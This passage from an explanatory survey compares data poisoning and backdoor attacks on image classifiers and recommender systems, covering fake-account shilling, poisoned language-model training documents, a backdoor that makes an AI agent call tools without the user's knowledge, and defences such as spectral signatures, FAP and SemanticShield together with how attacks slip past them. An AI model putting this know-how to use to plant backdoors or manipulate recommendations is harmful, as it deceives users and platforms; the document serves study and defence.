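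An attacker therefore does better to concentrate on a few places where the item can cross the threshold. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). They took a playlist model that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists. In their scenario, fans of a musician each add the same song to a playlist they own. When the fans added the song at a random position in about 200 playlists, the model never recommended it. When they put it straight after the rarest song in each playlist, the model recommended it for about 0.46% of test playlists, 23 times the fans' share of the data. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so a single addition can largely determine which song the model predicts will follow it.

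The lower bar does not make recommenders easier to attack overall. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten labels, so a random label would match the attacker's target one time in ten. The Amazon Books data used to test IndirectAD has 20,679 books, so a book ranked at random would be in the top 20 for about one user in 1,000. The attacker of a classifier also puts the trigger directly into the input to be labeled, whereas someone with fake accounts cannot change a real user's history and has to change the scores indirectly.

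Indirect changes are also hard to confine. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020), which introduced AUSH, points out that changing one user's recommendations takes many related records. Those records can change what other users see, which makes the attack easier to detect.

### No right answer to check against

When a network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the label is wrong. Anyone who looked through the BadNets training data would find images of a 1 labeled as a 5, and could correct the label or delete the image. But in the AlignPoison example, no fact determines whether a recommender should suggest a metal clamp after a digital caliper. If a shop sold the two together at a discount, its honest customers would leave much the same records as the fake accounts.

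The fans' playlists show how similar the two cases can be. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner allowed each fan only one change to a playlist, so that it would still be pleasant to listen to. The recommendations remained nearly as accurate. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, the loss of accuracy was no greater than if the song had displaced a relevant one in 15% of its appearances. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present this as a way for little-known artists to reach listeners, but they warn that one person with many playlists could use the same method for private gain. The training data could be identical in both cases, because the order of the songs does not reveal who owns the playlists.

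A platform can establish some facts about accounts, such as whether one person runs 200 of them, but these facts don't show what the right recommendation would have been. A fake profile can't be corrected the way a mislabelled photograph can, because it has no correct version to restore. The closest thing to ground truth in recommender research is the user's "true next item", the item they chose next. But the user chose only from what was on offer, and might have been just as happy with another item.

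### What counts as success

Researchers expect a classifier backdoor to work almost every time. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several standard classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, and the lowest attack success rate (ASR) was 96.7%. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a way to detect poisoned images, considers a defence unnecessary in practice when the ASR is below 50%, so a backdoor with an ASR of 1% would count as a failure.

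On a service with a million users, though, a target hit rate of 1% means that 10,000 people see the item. In the Amazon Books data, that would be about ten times the average book's exposure. The seller may not care which users see it. If 2% of them buy it, the seller makes 200 sales.

The two rates also have different denominators, because only ASR is limited to cases where the trigger is present. To compare them, multiply:

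share of users reached = P(trigger present) × success rate when it is present

Zhang and colleagues measured a 36.7-point rise for AlignPoison on Amazon's industrial products. That is about 30 times IndirectAD's best result on Amazon Books, 1.14%, which covers a selected group of similar users. But if 1% of shoppers had just bought one of the trigger items, AlignPoison would reach only about 0.37% of all shoppers, a smaller share than IndirectAD reached in its selected group.

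How often a trigger must work to be useful depends more on the attacker's aim than on the kind of model. Someone who wants the classifier in a particular car to miss a particular stop sign can't rely on a trigger that works one time in 100. A spam filter is also a classifier, but a spammer who sends a million messages could profit from a trigger that gets an extra 1% of them past it.

### Getting into the training data

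A recommender has to accept data from strangers. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) traces the attack to this requirement, since a service that stopped learning from ratings and page views would have little to base its recommendations on. The attacker is limited mainly by the number of accounts they can control. Wang and colleagues, who designed IndirectAD, calculate that the 0.05% share of fake accounts in their experiments would be 500 accounts on a platform with a million users.

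To poison a classifier, an attacker needs access to its supply chain, for example as the contractor who trains it or as a supplier of labelled images. The owner may know every supplier by name. But an attacker with this access can often choose both the image and its label, while a fake account used to attack a recommender can only do what the website allows.

Some recommenders give ordinary users deeper access. Wang and colleagues' survey describes decentralised systems in which each user's device trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send false changes directly, without having to find clicks that would produce them. In these systems, an ordinary account gives an attacker part of the power that the BadNets attacker had.

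### Reactions that return as training data

A recommender learns from how people react to its lists, which can strengthen or weaken an attack. A traffic-sign classifier doesn't usually learn from drivers' reactions to its mistakes. Suppose 500 fake accounts each record a purchase of a camera, and the recommender then shows it to 10,000 people. If 5% of them buy it, the next training run includes 500 genuine purchases, and deleting the fake accounts would remove only half of the total. If 0.1% buy it, there are only ten genuine purchases, and a service that counts ignored recommendations against an item might rank the camera lower than before.

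*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary push can have a lasting effect, although it studies a platform's own campaign and not an attack. In its model, a recommender that underestimates people's interest in a topic rarely shows it to them, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. A campaign that shows them the topic produces that data, and the feed can stay changed after the campaign ends. The same could happen when an attack promotes a product that people turn out to like.

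Real platforms provide evidence of both amplification and decay:

- **Votes on comments.** Muchnik and co-authors gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a false first vote, in an experiment with more than 100,000 comments. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* recounts, comments with a false upvote went on to attract more upvotes. Those with a false downvote attracted more votes of both kinds, and their final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. Because the assignment was random, the false votes must have caused the difference, but this was a reaction by readers and not by a trained recommender.
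- **Trending topics.** Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, studied 493 hashtags that organised campaigns in Turkey and India had tried to push onto Twitter's trending page. The campaigns had no outside event behind them, and the researchers could set aside the organisers' own tweets. Reaching the page increased new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes. In absolute terms, that was only about one extra tweet a minute.
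- **Fake views.** Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2024), in *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube*, recorded the hourly view counts of 270,133 French news and politics videos for a week after publication. YouTube made only about 10% of its corrections before a video had 80% of its real views, and 54% after the video had stopped gaining views. Videos that it corrected later were about three times as popular on average as those it corrected earlier.
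- **Fake reviews.** He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through Facebook. Average ratings rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for young products.

The YouTube result is weak evidence of amplification. YouTube's late removal of fake views could have let them attract real ones, but YouTube also has more time to make late corrections when a video stays popular for longer. Castaldo and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause, because YouTube does not publish when fake views arrive.

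The results suggest that people's opinion of the item decides much of the outcome. A false upvote encouraged readers to agree, but buyers of poor products left one-star reviews. The outcome also depends on the type of list. According to *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, ranking by popularity can amplify small early differences until the order becomes fixed, because people mostly look at the top of a list.

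None of these studies followed a personalised recommender through several rounds of retraining. Most papers on fake profiles train the recommender on the fake data once and measure the result, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave long-term effects to future work. Xing and colleagues came closer with the Like Trap simulation, in which the posts furthest from a user's profile appeared mainly after the first 100 rounds, once earlier likes had led up to them. But that recommender only updated a list of likes and never retrained. To test this directly, researchers could poison a recommender once, let users respond, delete the fake accounts and measure the target item's hit rate after each later training run.

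### How much poison an attack needs

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 250 images that each had a small mark and a false label. The network assigned close to 90% of marked test images to the attacker's class, and its accuracy on clean images was 92% to 93%, as high as without the attack. The 250 images equaled 5% of the 5,000 in a class, or 0.5% of the whole training set. Because the amount of clean data was fixed, we can't tell from this experiment whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set mattered.

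In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdooring a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

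A larger model may learn more from each example, which could have hidden the effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack was about as effective as before. The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. With that number fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

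The number of poisoned examples needed can be several times higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a language model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. No run reached an ASR of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

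For other classifiers, the evidence is mixed. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) kept the poisoned percentage fixed and changed the size of an image dataset. One attack always did more damage on larger datasets, while another sometimes did the most damage on a dataset of intermediate size. These attacks had no trigger, but they show that the percentage alone does not predict the damage. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study of a simple model, finds that poisoning a larger fraction of the data can weaken the response to a trigger that is already strong. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) also found that results depend heavily on the test setup, so the poisoning amounts below are only a rough comparison.

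| Experiment | Poisoned records | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 250 images | 0.5% of images | Close to 90% of triggered images get the target label |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | About 300 fake users | 5% of real users | Random target items in the top ten for 1% of users |
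| Wang and colleagues, Amazon Books | 10 fake users | About 0.05% of users | Target item in the top 20 in 1.14% of tests |

Does a recommender respond to the count or the share? The cosine formula from the earlier sections gives a partial answer, because it depends on the buyers of the two items and not on the total number of users. In the earlier example, a popular item had 100 buyers and an obscure one had 4, with one in common, and ten fake accounts raised their similarity from 0.05 to 0.28. Now suppose the service grows until the popular item has 1,000 buyers, while the obscure one is new and still has 4. Ten accounts give

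11 / √(1,010 × 14) = 0.09

and it takes about 88 to get back to 0.28. The attacker needs nearly the same share as before, but also reaches ten times as many owners of the popular item, so the cost per person hardly changes. If the attacker instead picks a niche item that still has 100 buyers, ten accounts are enough however large the service becomes. For this kind of recommender, the share that matters is the attacker's share of the buyers of those two items.

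The same reasoning may explain why clean data does so little to protect language models. Ordinary text almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. But every real customer who buys a popular caliper and then something other than the clamp contradicts AlignPoison's fake histories. If this is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter when the trigger is secret, such as BadRec's string, and their share of the training data should matter when the trigger is a popular item.

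Theoretical work on rankings that learn from each click gives more support to the share. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) limits the total amount of false feedback over T rounds. If S(t) is the list that the service shows in round t and c_(k,t) is the change the attacker makes to the feedback on item k, the limit is

Σ from t = 1 to T of max over k in S(t) of |c_(k,t)| ≤ C

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of clicks its robust algorithms lose rises in proportion to the level of corruption. A fixed number of fake clicks would therefore cause a smaller average loss per visit as traffic grows. *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (2022) finds that a small, constant fraction of hostile users can manipulate leading algorithms in systems that pool what they learn from different users. But these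 papers measure the overall quality of the recommendations, which can stay high even when one planted item does well.

The experiments on recommenders don't show whether an attack's effectiveness depends on the number of fake profiles or on their share of the data. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the fake share, AlignPoison became more effective on the industrial products but not on MicroLens. The real data did not change, so the number of fake profiles doubled too. Separating the two effects would require keeping the fake profiles fixed and adding real users, as Souly and colleagues did with clean text. None of the recommender experiments described so far does this.

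### Where the contrast weakens

Clean-label backdoors remove much of the difference in ground truth between labels and rankings. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so a reviewer who checks the labels finds no errors. This restriction makes the backdoor harder to plant. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two such attacks had attack success rates of only 48% and 2% when they poisoned a tenth of the target class. Its main tests therefore poison half of the class, which would be 2,500 images in CIFAR-10.

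An attack on a recommender that reads text may have to put its target first, as an attack on a classifier does, rather than just near the top. The system that BadRec attacked picks one title from a short list, so K is 1 and the marked title has to beat every other candidate. TALLRec answers yes or no, so it is effectively a classifier.

The difference in access is smaller when a language model is trained on text from the open web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset. The attacker doesn't need to be employed or trusted by the model's developer, just as a new customer doesn't need to be trusted by a shopping site. Such a backdoor can weaken over time too, even without feedback from users. When the researchers continued training on clean text, a backdoor that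 made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

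## Finding fake users and poisoned records

Poisoned records stay in the training data, so the model's owner can look for them, delete them and retrain the model. Defenders of both classifiers and recommenders mostly look for records that stand out statistically, which works well against simple attacks. Newer attacks use more carefully chosen records, and in several published tests the poisoned records looked more ordinary than the genuine ones.

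### Outliers within a class

Tran and colleagues proposed the spectral-signature test for image classifiers in 2018. The owner first trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included. Because the trigger predicts the attacker's label so well, the network's internal representations (the vectors it computes for each image on the way to a label) come to exaggerate it. Within a class, the poisoned images therefore end up some distance from the honest ones. The owner then does the following for each class:

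1. Average the representations R(x_i) of all images with that label, and subtract the average R̄ from each one.
2. Find the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most, which is their top singular vector.
3. Give each image the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the class might contain.

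Finally, the owner retrains the network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones. The clean representations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned group is centred 10 units away. The overall average lies 0.9 units from the clean centre, and v points towards the poisoned group. A typical poisoned image scores about 83 and a typical clean one about 2.

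Tran and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR-10 backdoors, adding 250 or 500 marked images to one class. In a selection of 16 runs, the test deleted every poisoned image in nine runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was never more than 0.8 percentage points above the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. With 250 poisoned images, the test deletes 375 images from the class, at least 125 of them clean, but losing a few clean images does little harm.

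The test needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, which the owner has to guess in practice. It also needs the network's representations, because the poison did not stand out enough in the raw pixels to be detected.

Activation clustering, another common test, sorts the same kind of representations into two groups within each class and checks whether one group looks like a separate, poisoned population. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, report that recent work on models of program code often found spectral signatures more effective.

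### Poison that hides among honest images

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) designed poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger, which the attacker reveals only at test time. They adapted the method of *Poison Frogs!* to backdoors, altering pictures from the target class until the network represented them much like pictures from another class with the trigger pasted on. No pixel changed by more than 16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

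The researchers gave the spectral test an advantage by specifying which class they had poisoned. That class had 800 honest images and 100 poisoned ones, and the test deleted 135 images. It deleted no poisoned images in eight of ten experiments, and it deleted 55 and 8 of them in the other two. Deleting 135 images at random would have removed about 15 poisoned ones on average. In most experiments, then, the poisoned images were closer to the average along v than the honest images.

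The spectral test may have failed partly because Saha and colleagues trained only the network's last layer. The test relies on the earlier layers learning to amplify the trigger, which they could not do in this setting.

Le and colleagues show that the test's results also depend heavily on its settings. They poisoned models that write one-sentence summaries of program code, so that a trigger in the code made them output a false assurance about loading from the disk safely. The triggers were a fixed piece of code, code generated from a grammar, or changes adapted to each program. With the usual settings for code models, the test scores each example along ten directions instead of one and deletes 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. They compared these settings with the best of 28 other combinations. The table gives the ASR after deletion and retraining.

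| Trigger | Poisoned share of training examples | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

When 1% of the examples were poisoned, both columns were zero for all three triggers. The paper says the usual settings were worse than the best ones in six of the nine cases, but in its results the best settings gave a lower ASR in only five. The "best" column is also too optimistic as a guide to practice, because the researchers chose those settings by retraining on each option and measuring the attack, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

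The paper also found that the share of poisoned examples deleted poorly predicted whether the backdoor still worked. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

### Ratings that deviate, and users who don't fit in

The earliest shilling detectors used features that an analyst could compute by hand. A common one measures how far a user's ratings are from everyone else's, and gives more weight to items with few ratings:

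deviation(u) = (1/N_u) · Σ over items i that u rated of |r_ui − r̄_i| / n_i

Here N_u is the number of items the user rated, r_ui is the user's rating of item i, r̄_i is the item's average rating, and n_i is its number of ratings. Suppose a book has four ratings that average 2 stars. Someone who gives it 5 stars adds 3/4, or 0.75, to the sum. For a best-seller with 1,000 ratings, a rating one star away from the average adds 0.001.

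The feature gets weaker as the attack grows. After ten fake users have given the book 5 stars, it has 14 ratings that average 4.14, and each fake rating adds only 0.06. The average attack also keeps its filler ratings close to each item's average, and click or purchase data has no ratings to compare. Some detectors therefore combine features. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of DeR-TIA, which finds accounts that work as a group by also analyzing which items the suspects are promoting.

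Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data. He proposed simpler statistical tests that need no labelled examples of fake users. The best known, usually called PCA-VarSelect, which he later developed with Nejdl, uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the main patterns in a table. It treats each user as a variable, computes how strongly each one contributes to the leading patterns (its loading), and deletes the users with the smallest loadings. The spectral test uses the same mathematics but deletes the examples with the largest values.

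The reversal makes sense because the leading patterns have different causes. Within one class of images, poison can be the largest source of variation, so the images that score highest on the leading pattern are suspect. Across a shop's users, the leading patterns come from tastes that many real people share. A fake user with randomly chosen items matches few of those tastes, so it has small loadings on those patterns.

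Suppose 1,000 real users have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, and ten fake users have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but only 0.05 with real users. Each fake user's loading on the leading component is about 0.17 times a real user's, so PCA-VarSelect would delete the fake users first. If the fake users' correlation with real users were also 0.3, their loadings would be 1.02 times a real user's, and the method would delete real users first.

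Li and colleagues tested PCA-VarSelect on MovieLens-1M. It caught 75% of bandwagon profiles and 53% of random ones, but none of the fake users from four newer attacks, which learn what to put in each profile. It also flagged about 17% of real users. With 60 fake users in the data, flagging 17% of accounts at random would have caught about ten of them, so the fake users from the newer attacks probably looked more typical than the average real user.

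### What replaces the class

The spectral test compares images that have the same label, but a shopper's history has no label. The simplest substitute is to treat all users as one class. Le and colleagues had a similar problem with code summaries, which are free text, and deleted a fixed 10% or 15% of the training examples.

A class does not have to be uniform. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", added cars marked with a trigger, and found that the test still deleted every poisoned image. But shoppers vary far more than two kinds of animal, and fake users can be a much smaller share of the data. The paper proves that the test can separate honest from poisoned records when their averages μ_D and μ_W satisfy

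‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits the variance of each group in any direction. If 5% of the records are poisoned, the averages have to be at least 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.05%, the smallest share of fake accounts in the IndirectAD experiments, they have to be about 110 apart. The test may succeed with a smaller gap, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

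The buyers of each item could also be treated as a class. In an earlier example, an obscure item had four real buyers and an attacker added ten fake ones. The fakes are the majority, so a search for outliers would delete the real customers. The popular item in the same example had 100 real buyers, so ten fakes would make up 9% of its class, a share the spectral test handles well on images. But the shop does not know which item to check. If it deleted the most unusual 1% of buyers for every item, someone who had bought 22 items would have about a 20% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the tests are independent.

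For a recommender that predicts the next item, that item is the closest thing to a label. Treating it as one doesn't solve the problem of size either. In the MicroLens data that Zhang and colleagues used for AlignPoison, each target item appeared one to five times before the attack. The smaller budget allowed about 190 fake histories. If the researchers divided these evenly among 20 targets, each target got nine or ten, so most of the histories that led to it were fake.

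That imbalance could be a warning sign, so an operator could search for obscure items that nearly always follow the same popular one. Zhang and colleagues did not test this search. It would also flag legitimate accessories, such as a case made for one model of caliper.

### Following suspicion from account to account

A detector that uses the links between users and items doesn't need classes. *Catch the Black Sheep* (2015) uses these links in a label propagation method called FAP (fraudulent action propagation). FAP starts with some suspicious users or actions and spreads suspicion scores from them through the graph of users and items, updating every score over many rounds.

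Suppose one account has a suspicion score of 1 and all the others have 0. That account bought an obscure item with four buyers and a best-seller with 100. In a simple version of the method, an item's score is the average of its buyers' scores, so the obscure item gets 0.25 and the best-seller gets 0.01. Each user's new score is then the average score of the items they bought. Another account that bought the obscure item and one item with a score of 0 gets 0.125, but it would get only 0.005 if it had bought the best-seller instead of the obscure item. The method can therefore find accounts that share an obscure target even if the rest of their histories have nothing in common. However, a badly chosen starting account spreads suspicion to honest customers.

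### Asking a language model to read the history

These methods treat items only as identifiers. SemanticShield also uses their titles and descriptions, which can show whether one person would plausibly have chosen all the items in a history. Running a language model on every account would take a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues first narrow the list with two filters that need much less. One flags any user whose history is too similar to another user's after PCA. The other flags users with a high proportion of unpopular items. A language model then classifies each flagged user as real or fake based on their history. It never checks fake users that neither filter flagged.

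The researchers first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, without extra training, rate each history from 1 to 5, and they treated any history rated below 3 as fake. They then trained SemanticShield, a much smaller model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. The reward penalised missing a fake user more heavily than flagging a real one.

The table gives the share of fake users caught, averaged over six attacks, followed by the share of real users wrongly flagged. MIND contains news reading histories, and Clothing comes from Amazon. The paper calls the second method CBS and describes it in the same terms as *Catch the Black Sheep*.

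| Detector | MovieLens-1M | MIND | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
| FAP (CBS) | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield's detection rates are all consistent with tests of 60 fake users each, in which case it would have missed only three of 1,080. However, it had trained on fake users from the same six attacks. Llama's results better show how well a model can judge histories without seeing such examples. On the first two datasets, Llama was no better than FAP at catching fake users, though it raised fewer false alarms. SemanticShield also caught between 96.7% and 100% of fake users from two attacks left out of its training, with a false alarm rate no higher than before.

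Both of those attacks target recommenders that learn from interactions. A campaign designed to pass this kind of audit would be a harder test. It could choose items that belong together, as AlignPoison does by using only prefixes after which the clean recommender already lists the trigger item. AlignPoison's histories also contain at most four items, so an auditor has little to examine. The P-Scanner defence performs a separate task, searching titles for a planted string.

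### Tests on AlignPoison and IndirectAD

Zhang and colleagues ran FAP on AlignPoison's fake users and set its threshold to flag 1% of real users. It caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fakes across three datasets, two attack budgets and two ways of building the graph. Flagging 1% of all accounts at random would have done about as well. These rates are far below the 77% to 95% in Li and colleagues' tests, but the comparison isn't direct because Zhang and colleagues didn't start from confirmed fakes. They started from five users chosen by their activity, the size of their histories and the rarity of their items. A platform that had already identified some of the attacker's accounts might do much better.

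They also tried a method closer to the spectral test. They averaged the recommender's internal representations over each history to get a vector h, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from typical clean histories:

d(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average clean vector and Σ describes how the clean vectors vary. Dividing by Σ makes a step in an unusual direction count for more than a step in a common one.

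The paper reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake record gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.71 for AlignPoison, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 for fake histories that put best-sellers before the trigger. But the researchers measured each fake history only up to the trigger item, leaving out the target. AlignPoison chooses the earlier items to match real histories, and the target is the part most likely to look odd. A test that included the step from trigger to target might find more fakes.

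Wang and colleagues report that the FAP detector's AUC against the IndirectAD attack was never above 0.22. A detector that could not tell fake users from real ones would have an AUC of about 0.5. At 0.22, FAP gave the fake user a lower suspicion score than the real user in 78% of pairs. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78, so they contain useful information about who is fake.

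However, an operator couldn't simply reverse FAP in advance, because the fake users in Li and colleagues' tests got high scores and a reversed detector would have missed them. Checking both ends of the scale would catch more kinds of attack but also flag more real people. The operator would need some confirmed fakes from the current attack to know which end to check.

Wang and colleagues also designed a simple test that counts how often each pair of items in a user's history appears together across the site. It averages these counts over all the pairs and treats a higher average as more suspicious. On Amazon Books, the test detected IndirectAD's fake users with an AUC of 0.72 when there were ten of them and 0.67 when there were five. For the earlier attack used as a comparison, the AUCs were 0.60 and 0.55. IndirectAD's fake users therefore tended to have items that appear together more often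 than a real customer's items do, which is another case of fake users looking too typical.

These figures are very uncertain because there are so few fake users. An AUC of 0.72 based on ten fakes has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gap between the two attacks could be due to chance. In another test, only some of the ten profiles contained the trigger item and target item together.

| Attack | Fake profiles with both items | Target item's HR@20 | AUC |
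|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | Not applicable | 0.31% | 0.60 |
| IndirectAD | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 |
| IndirectAD | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

At 30%, the attack was about as hard to detect as the earlier attack but kept less than a quarter of its advantage in hit rate. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between promoting an item and avoiding detection, and do not claim that IndirectAD evades every detector.

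### A million users and 500 fakes

Even a detector with a high AUC can be impractical when fake users are rare. IndirectAD's smaller budget would be 500 fake accounts on a platform with a million users. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9,995 of the 999,500 real users. Even if it also caught all 500 fakes, fewer than one in twenty flagged accounts would be fake.

The table applies the published rates to this platform. It assumes the rates would be the same at this size and against this attack, which favors the detectors.

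| Detector | Fakes caught | Real people flagged | Fake share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection, 1% false positives | 500 | 9,995 | 4.8% |
| FAP at its best rate against AlignPoison | 6 | 9,995 | 0.06% |
| SemanticShield at its MovieLens-1M rates | 500 | 700 | 42% |
| SemanticShield at its Clothing rates | 499 | 5,097 | 8.9% |

This platform has 1,999 real users for every fake one, so for half of the flagged accounts to be fake, a detector that caught every fake could wrongly flag only 0.05% of real users. SemanticShield's average false-positive rate on MovieLens-1M is close to that, but its training makes it less suited to this platform. Li and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of fake and real users and penalised missed fakes more heavily than false alarms.

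The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Closing 9,995 honest accounts would be unacceptable. The operator could instead keep serving those customers and leave their histories out of the next training run, which would remove only 1% of the data. That is closer to what Tran and colleagues do with honest images. But detectors tend to flag unusual people, so leaving out their histories would mostly hurt niche products and the customers who like them. Operators can also ask flagged users to verify their accounts, or use a training method that gives suspicious records less weight.

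Raising the detection threshold flags fewer real customers but lets more fakes through, and a few fakes may be enough for an attack to work. A detector that caught 90% of 50 fake accounts would miss five. On Amazon Books, five were enough for the IndirectAD attack to raise its target item's hit rate from zero to 0.38%.

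## Classifier backdoor defences tried on recommenders

If poisoned records get past the detectors, an operator can still inspect each input before the model answers, or examine the trained model for a planted response. Researchers developed both kinds of defence for classifiers. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* reports the most direct test on recommenders. It introduced BadRec, the attack that plants a string in item titles, and tried eight defences against it, four of which cover the main ideas.

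### Four defences against a marked title

STRIP looks for an output that will not change. In its original setting, it blends an incoming image with several unrelated ones and classifies each blend. The label of an ordinary stop sign varies from blend to blend. But a trigger sends any image that contains it to the attacker's class, as *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) explains, so the label of a triggered image hardly varies. A simple way to measure the variation is entropy,

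H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of blends that get label k. If ten blends all get the same label, H is 0. If they divide equally among five labels, H is 1.61. In the recommender test, the researchers altered the user's history instead of an image and set the entropy threshold at 0.4.

ONION looks for out-of-place words using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) explains that a word inserted out of context makes a text less fluent, which raises its perplexity. ONION removes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. If a title has a perplexity of 400 with a word and 100 without it, the word's suspicion score is 300. ONION normally deletes suspicious words, but in this test the researchers dropped the whole item from the list if a word scored above 150.

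Paraphrasing is meant to destroy the trigger without having to find it first. One version for ordinary text translates the input into German and back, which is assumed to remove the trigger but keep the meaning. In the recommender test, a language model rewrote every title on the list.

P-Scanner, the paper's own defence, is a language model trained to detect planted strings in titles. The researchers took titles from a Netflix dataset, left some unchanged, and added either one random token or three to six to the others. A second language model rewrote these triggers to make them more varied and fluent. Whenever the scanner misclassified a rewritten trigger, the researchers trained the second model to produce more like it, then trained the scanner on the harder examples. Once trained, the scanner checks the catalogue in advance and removes any item it flags.

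The table shows results for the character code "U+0D2E" at the end of a title. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the share of ordinary lists on which the model ranked the user's true next item first.

| Defence | LastFM | MovieLens | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% / 50.4% | 95.7% / 47.4% | 99.5% / 43.9% |
| STRIP | 45.9% / 45.5% | 85.1% / 47.4% | 78.4% / 44.2% |
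| ONION | 91.0% / 44.6% | 92.6% / 46.3% | 73.9% / 32.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.5% / 30.1% | 2.2% / 27.1% | 5.4% / 33.4% |
| P-Scanner | 0% / 41.0% | 0% / 42.1% | 0% / 41.8% |

STRIP's poor result on MovieLens is puzzling because the poisoned model recommended the marked film to nearly every user in the test, so altering one user's history should rarely have changed the recommendation. The threshold or the measure of randomness may be at fault, and a better-tuned STRIP might do well against this trigger. But a popular item that suits almost everyone also stays on the list when the history changes, so a looser threshold would start to flag legitimate recommendations. STRIP doesn't have this problem with traffic signs.

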